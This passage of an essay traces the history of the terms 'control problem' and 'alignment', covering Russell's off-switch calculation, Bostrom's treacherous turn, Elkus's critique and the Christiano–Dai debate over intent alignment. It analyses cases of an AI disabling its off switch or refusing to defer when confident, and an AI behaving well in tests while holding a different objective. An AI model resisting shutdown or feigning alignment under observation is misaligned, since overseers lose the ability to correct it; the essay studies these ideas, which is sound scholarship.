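His own example involves Harriet, who wants paperclips and staples, and her robot Robbie. A paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, after which Robbie can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. But Robbie would take two staples to mean that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $50.60. If she gives up ten cents and makes one of each to show him that she values them about equally, he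 makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00, which is 40 cents more.

### The off switch

In the most important result, Russell argues that a machine unsure of what people want may have a reason to leave its off switch alone. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable the switch, since it cannot achieve anything once it is turned off.

A simplified version of his example shows why. A robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +60 or −40 to its owner. The owner knows which, but the robot does not. If the robot just acts, it can expect 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it proposes the action and lets the owner decide, the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one, so it can expect 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30. Deferring is the best choice by the robot's own standard, so it doesn't need a separate rule about obeying.

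Real owners make mistakes. If the owner judges wrongly with probability *e*, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one, deferring is worth 0.5 × (1 − *e*) × 60 − 0.5 × *e* × 40 = 30 − 50*e*. This exceeds the 10 the robot gets from acting without deferring only if *e* is below 0.4. With these numbers, a robot whose owner is wrong half the time does better by not deferring.

The robot's confidence matters even more than the owner's reliability. Suppose that after watching its owner for a long time, the robot is 90% sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50, and deferring is worth 54 − 58*e*. Deferring is now better only if the owner is wrong less than about 7% of the time. The better the robot knows people, or thinks it does, the less reason it has to let them stop it.

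This is harmless if the machine is right. For example, a very good assistant should perhaps not let a toddler switch it off halfway across a motorway. The danger is a machine that is confident but wrong because its model of human behaviour was mistaken from the start. That is when people would most want the switch to work. Russell's requirement that the machine give no preference a probability of zero helps, but does not guarantee that it will interpret what it sees correctly.

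### Russell's sense and Bostrom's

Russell and Bostrom both worried about a machine that pursues the wrong goal and is too powerful to stop. In Bostrom's scheme, Russell's proposal is a kind of motivation selection. *Superintelligence* has a section on a similar idea, value learning, and the 2017 slides list inferring goals from behaviour first under technical research.

Russell adds a way around Bostrom's 2003 argument that an agent will protect its present goals. Russell's machine would protect its goal too, but that goal is to give people what they want, and a person reaching for the off switch is evidence about what they want. When people correct the machine, it learns more about its goal, but the goal stays the same.

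Russell also moved the problem closer to the present. Bostrom thought it begins when a project is about to build something smarter than people, while Russell thought every machine with a fixed objective has a mild version of it. This made the subject easier for engineers with no opinion about superintelligence to take seriously. "Control" was also a slightly odd word for what Russell proposed, since his machine does what people would want and sometimes has good reason to overrule what they say.

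Russell's approach does not settle how anyone would know they had built such a machine. An AI with a different objective could behave like a perfect assistant in tests, for the reasons Bostrom gave in his account of the treacherous turn. The off-switch calculation assumes that the robot's objective is to satisfy its owner's preferences, which nobody can confirm from its good behaviour.

Some reviewers did not accept that there was a problem to solve. David Leslie argued in *Nature* that a robot that suffocates everyone to fix the oceans would not be intelligent, and Melanie Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgment. This is close to the Kantian possibility that Chalmers had raised in 2010. A machine may need common sense to be so capable. But knowing that people need oxygen would be useful to it whatever its goals,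 and having that knowledge does not mean it would aim to keep them alive.

### Whose control?

Adam Elkus, who writes about technology and military affairs, objected to the idea of control on different grounds. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) is mainly about Wiener and those who took up his warning. Wiener liked the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to do his chores and cannot make it stop. Elkus points out that this story is told from the point of view of the person who cast the spell, not of the other people in the house. Elkus mentions neither Bostrom nor Russell, but the objection also applies to them.

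His example is Jessica, a teenager in a story by a pseudonymous security writer. She has an old laptop, no money for antivirus software and no time to learn about free alternatives. Eventually her camera and microphone are recording her without her knowledge, though no machine has escaped its designers. The security industry grew up protecting armies and large organizations, so it built tools for them, and people like Jessica got little help. If "control" means that technology does what its designers intend, it leaves out everyone the designers were not thinking about.

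This criticism of the name seems right. Someone who hears that researchers are working on "the control problem" could easily suppose that solving it will make AI fine for everybody. Dewey's essay and Bostrom's talk both deny this, but people who know only the titles won't learn that. Russell's first principle has a related gap, because it refers to "human preferences" without specifying which humans, and people want incompatible things. He devotes a chapter of his book to how a machine should weigh one person's wishes against another's.

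That does not mean the designers' problem is less urgent. Even if everyone an AI affects, Jessica included, had an equal say in what it should do, their decision would make no difference if nobody could get the machine to carry it out. Elkus himself supplies another part of the reply, which comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Knowing who built a technology, and why, often tells us little about what it eventually does. Once the technology is mature, its effects can differ from what anyone intended, and the problem is again that its makers do not control it.

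Elkus also complains that these thinkers have imagined an unbeatable monster, like the ones in horror films, and then offered to beat it with mathematics. This criticism doesn't apply to Bostrom and Russell. They agree that people would lose such a fight, so they want to settle what the machine is like before anyone switches it on.

He is more persuasive about the danger of dependence. Following Winner, he describes people who adopt a technology because it helps them and come to rely on it until they can no longer do without it. He gives the example of armies. As fighting speeds up to the pace of machines, military analysts tell the civilians they answer to that armies can keep up only by handing over more control to machines, and each step makes the next harder to refuse. This could happen even if every system obeyed its operators perfectly. Bostrom's definition barely covers such a case,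 though Russell comes near it when he asks, towards the end of his book, how much of their own autonomy people should keep.

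## How "alignment" displaced the name, and what "control" means now (2014-2026)

By the time Russell put "the problem of control" on the cover of *Human Compatible*, most researchers in the field had replaced Bostrom's term with "alignment", which Russell had helped to introduce five years earlier.

### Where "alignment" came from

On 14 November 2014, a few months after *Superintelligence* came out, Edge.org published *Of myths and moonshine*, a short essay by Russell about fears of AI. Russell (2014) warned that the goal programmers give a machine may not match the values of the human race, which are hard to pin down. He wanted researchers to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" rather than pure intelligence. He called this the value alignment problem and thought people would have to solve it even for fairly unintelligent machines that work around humans. He expected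 it to become an ordinary part of AI research, as containment is of nuclear fusion research.

In another piece for Edge, Russell described how such research might begin. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning can learn that the owner values coffee at that hour. The robot learns this so that it can help, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell later developed this idea into the assistance game.

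MIRI changed its vocabulary that same autumn. Its draft research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. In the agenda, which MIRI later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They suggest in a footnote that "the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording than "human interests", since they did not want people to benefit at the expense of animals or sentient machines.

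MIRI deliberately left out the word "value". Its staff worried that readers would take "value alignment" to mean only the problem of teaching a machine what people value. The staff also wanted to know how to build a machine that reliably pursues any goal at all and lets its programmers correct it.

Accounts of who coined the term conflict. In *AI alignment*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Russell with "value alignment problem". A member of MIRI's staff recalled that Russell suggested "alignment" to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as a name for the field. But Russell reportedly later told the co-host of an event, who had asked him, that he had not coined the name. This denial is second-hand, and it is unclear whether he meant "value alignment problem" or "alignment". Both accounts could be true if Russell recommended a word already in circulation.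 Earlier MIRI papers had occasionally described AI as aligned with human values, without using the word as a name for anything.

The longer phrase is at least twelve years older than his essay. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) starts from the principal-agent problem, with a user as the principal and a machine as the agent. The machine's values differ from the user's, and it can perceive and do only a limited range of things. The paper sets out conditions under which the user could trust the machine and proves that it is always possible to create them. Bostrom's problem is harder because his agent understands the situation better than its principal does.

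An answer in the LessWrong thread *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?* suggests that this paper may have influenced Russell, but gives no evidence and notes that the paper had only 18 citations. The phrase may simply come easily to anyone who thinks about delegating work to a machine.

### From "AI control" to "AI alignment"

Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, at first used Bostrom's word "control". He called his blog "AI Control" and used the phrase to mean getting an AI to try to do what you want. He reserved "the alignment problem" for building AI that shares human values, including clarifying what those values are.

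In 2017, by Christiano's account, Rob Bensinger of MIRI started an email discussion with about a dozen people who often used these terms. Bensinger proposed "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem", because he thought most people already used it that way. He later clarified that he meant only the agency problem between people and their AI, not the one between a sponsor and its programmers. Christiano had no strong feelings about terminology, so he went along with the others and renamed his blog "AI Alignment".

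The word spread quickly after that. The researcher Rohin Shah launched the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018, and the AI Alignment Forum took its name in July. According to the same LessWrong answer, this was when the term took off, and almost every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI's, including the names of teams at OpenAI and papers from DeepMind. This seems right for the two-word phrase, but "value alignment" has had a separate history, and Stanford students were still attending lectures under that title in 2026.

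Wikipedia adopted the new name more slowly. In April 2020 its editors replaced the term "motivation control" with "alignment" but kept the article's old title. *AI control problem* (2020), a copy of the article that a blogger posted that November, still has Bostrom's term in its title. So for a while Wikipedia presented alignment as one part of the control problem, which fits Bostrom's division of methods into two classes. It now has separate articles on AI alignment and capability control.

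In October 2020 the writer Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem*, which introduced many general readers to the new name. Christian begins with software already in use, including COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had criticized it as biased. Bostrom's definition of the control problem excludes such programs because it covers only superintelligence. In 2024 the *New York Times* put Christian's book first on a list of the five best books about AI.

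### Why they preferred the new word

On the Arbital page, which LessWrong now hosts, Yudkowsky writes that "control problem" can "sound adversarial", as if a rocket were already pointed in a bad direction and somebody had to wrestle with it. He wanted a word for pointing it the right way to begin with. MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* develops the comparison. A Moon mission has to leave Earth safely and choose a landing site, but it also needs the technical work of getting the rocket to that site, which is harder than carefully pointing its nose. MIRI called this technical work alignment.

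Yudkowsky also disliked "AI safety" because it suggests that safety is something extra. Engineers do not have a separate theory for building bridges that stay up.

Christiano mentioned that some people had been unhappy with the term "control problem", and pointed out that it differs slightly in meaning from "alignment". The control problem is how to cope with an AI whose goals may differ from its operator's. Alignment is one way to do this, by making sure the goals never differ, so it excludes methods such as keeping the AI in a very secure box. By 2018 he saw a tentative consensus in favour of the alignment approach.

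AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* explains the reasoning behind that consensus in a footnote: if people cannot control a superintelligence that is not on their side, making it safe amounts to getting it on their side. Bostrom had reached much the same conclusion when he called capability control a temporary measure. Researchers who agreed with his book therefore had a reason to stop calling its subject the "control problem."

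The complaint that "control" sounds adversarial is a little unfair to Bostrom, since half the methods he described work by shaping the AI's goals. But most people who hear the term never read his book. "Alignment" can mislead in the other direction, because it suggests a final adjustment to a machine that mostly works and draws attention away from what to do if alignment fails. It is also less clear to outsiders. An economist at Smith College who teaches the subject to undergraduates wrote in the LessWrong thread that "AI safety" is far easier for newcomers to understand.

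Russell never settled on one term. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (April 2015) described his aim as keeping intelligent machines "aligned with human values", but the open letter he had drafted that January used the phrase "robust and beneficial" AI. In his slides, Russell (2017) called for "provably beneficial systems" and used "value alignment" only as the heading for one line of research. In 2019 he used "the problem of control". In a later exchange in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he spoke of people "working on alignment" and said that none of those he knew wanted to give machines a single universal set of values.

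### What each name counts as a solution

Three invented cases show how the terms differ. In each one, the AI is a superintelligence.

- **The prisoner.** An AI that wants only to make paperclips runs on a sealed computer. It designs useful medicines for its operators because it has no way out, and the box holds.
- **The helper.** An AI with full access to the internet runs a country's power grid. It sincerely tries to do what its operators want.
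- **The accomplice.** An AI does exactly what its operator tells it to do, and the operator wants to murder his political opponents.

| | The prisoner | The helper | The accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem (Bostrom) | Solved while the box holds | Solved if it does what they want | Solved |
| Intent alignment (Christiano) | Not solved | Solved | Solved |
| Value alignment (Russell) | Not solved | Solved only if their wishes suit everyone else | Not solved |
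| Alignment in the broad sense (Yudkowsky) | Solved if the results are good | Solved if the results are good | Not solved |

The row for the control problem uses the definition in Bostrom's preface. The accomplice would count as a failure under the wider definition on r/ControlProblem, which requires AI to benefit humanity.

Bostrom's term and Christiano's differ most clearly when applied to a confined AI whose goals are not beneficial. A paperclip maker that never escapes and cures diseases would meet Yudkowsky's broad definition of alignment, because he defines the field by its outcomes. This is an odd result, since nobody at MIRI would call the machine itself aligned. It fails the 2014 definition because its goals are not beneficial.

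The helper looks like a success by every standard until it makes a mistake, such as misjudging how much spare power the hospitals need, and patients die. Christiano would still call it aligned, because his definition concerns an AI's motives and not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an aligned AI buys apples for someone who prefers oranges because it has misunderstood what that person likes. He also allowed that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one by accident. Bostrom wanted to control what a superintelligence would do, so in his terms the hospital error would be a failure.

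By January 2017, there was already confusion about whose values an AI should be aligned with. Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017) reports that AI researchers, when pressed on what "value-aligned AI" meant, typically answered that it meant aligned with the user's values, whereas Russell had been writing about the values of the human race. The two meanings conflict if the user is a murderer, because an AI aligned with that user's values would be an accomplice.

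Teachers still have to explain the ambiguity. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), from a Stanford course on machine learning, distinguishes an AI that does what its user intends from one that does what the user prefers or what is in the user's best interest. It then points out that all of these leave out "people other than the user", and adds a reading on which an AI is aligned if it does what is morally right, which rules out the accomplice even though it does what its user intends.

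### The narrow sense and the broad one

Christiano wrote in April 2018 that an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He knew this definition was narrower than some others. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he called it "intent alignment", now the usual way to distinguish it from broader definitions. Yudkowsky uses "alignment" for all research on how to develop advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes in the real world, including research on how quickly AI might become more capable.

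Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, argued with Christiano about this for years. Dai thought that MIRI had used the broad sense first and that more people had learned the word from MIRI, so they would assume Christiano's methods were meant to solve many more problems than he intended.

Christiano replied that the broad definition has no limits, because somebody who makes AI better at predicting the weather, or studies its effects on inequality, could claim to work on alignment if the work leads to good outcomes. He also pointed to MIRI's 2014 definition, which he considered basically the same as his own, and to its researchers' work, nearly all of which fitted the narrow sense.

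He was right that a field needs boundaries, but the 2014 definition supports him less than he thought. A system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals" would not help to murder anyone, while an intent-aligned system might. Christiano did not always keep to the narrow sense either. *AI alignment topics*, his undated note to people seeking funding, describes alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is much closer to MIRI's usage.

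Dai also objected that if "alignment" covers only motives, other dangers may look less important than they are. An AI that sincerely tries to help could give people more power than they know how to use, or persuade them of a moral argument that is wrong. Rohin Shah answered that a well-motivated AI would probably realize that it should first help people understand their own values, and should do nothing drastic and irreversible in the meantime. Dai asked how the AI could tell which actions were irreversible in a way that mattered if it did not yet know what people valued.

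This is a serious problem for Shah's answer, at least when the AI is very unsure what people value. An AI with a few likely theories of what people value can avoid actions that would be disastrous under any of them. If it has hardly any idea, almost everything it could do, including doing nothing, might be disastrous under some theory. Christiano conceded that he should not have used a definition to suggest which problems were less urgent, though he still wanted a separate word for an AI's motives.

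Bensinger, who had proposed the change of name, later defended "AI alignment" in *Don't call it AI alignment* as a good term for the technical work. But he called it imperfect because it can be confused with Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment". He was willing to use "AGI existential safety" for the larger task of making the arrival of general AI go well.

"Alignment" also came to cover more everyday work. Some LessWrong users complained when OpenAI used the word for training its language models to follow instructions, since they thought this only made the models more capable. Christiano distinguished teaching a model to understand an instruction, which makes it more capable, from training it to follow instructions it already understands, which he considered alignment. He added that alignment had never meant only preventing AI from killing everyone. For that narrower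 goal, Yudkowsky and others half-jokingly adopted "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name so ugly that others were unlikely to use it for a milder problem.

People who agree on what alignment is can still disagree about what would count as solving it. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, sets a fairly modest standard. It does not require perfect motives, a guarantee that people could safely build even more intelligent systems, or a method efficient enough to compete with reckless rivals. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to determine everything that followed, which left less room for partial success.

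### "Control" in 2026

"The control problem" is still in use. AISafety.info lists it among the less common terms and notes that some people use "AI control" for every way of preventing dangerous behaviour and "alignment" only for giving an AI the right values. In a discussion of *The problem with the word "alignment"*, one commenter uses Bostrom's term for the problem of avoiding an AI takeover and counts value alignment as part of it. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often writers use each term, so the evidence for the shift to "alignment" is the names of institutions and the judgement of people in the field.

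"AI control" now also names a narrower research programme, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm even if they are misaligned. The prisoner would meet that standard, though not the standard of intent alignment.

Policymakers more often use "control" in the phrase "loss of control", which refers to AI systems coming to operate outside human control. A report Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department, quoted in *The Problem*, warned that people could lose control of general AI and that this might wipe out humanity. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes loss of control among the risks its signatories agree to assess, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report also uses the phrase. UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham made human control the theme of a statement on 30 November 2026.

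This language suits governments because they can name an outcome to prevent without committing to any theory of what an AI wants. It also covers the gradual dependence on machines that worried Elkus. But "human control" does not specify which humans, and the accomplice is under human control the whole time.

Bostrom has adopted the newer name too, and uses it on his website to describe the 2003 paper. The name fits the paper if "alignment" is meant in its broad sense. In the paper, Bostrom warned against a superintelligence that served only the people who paid for it, but by Christiano's definition such a system could be perfectly aligned.
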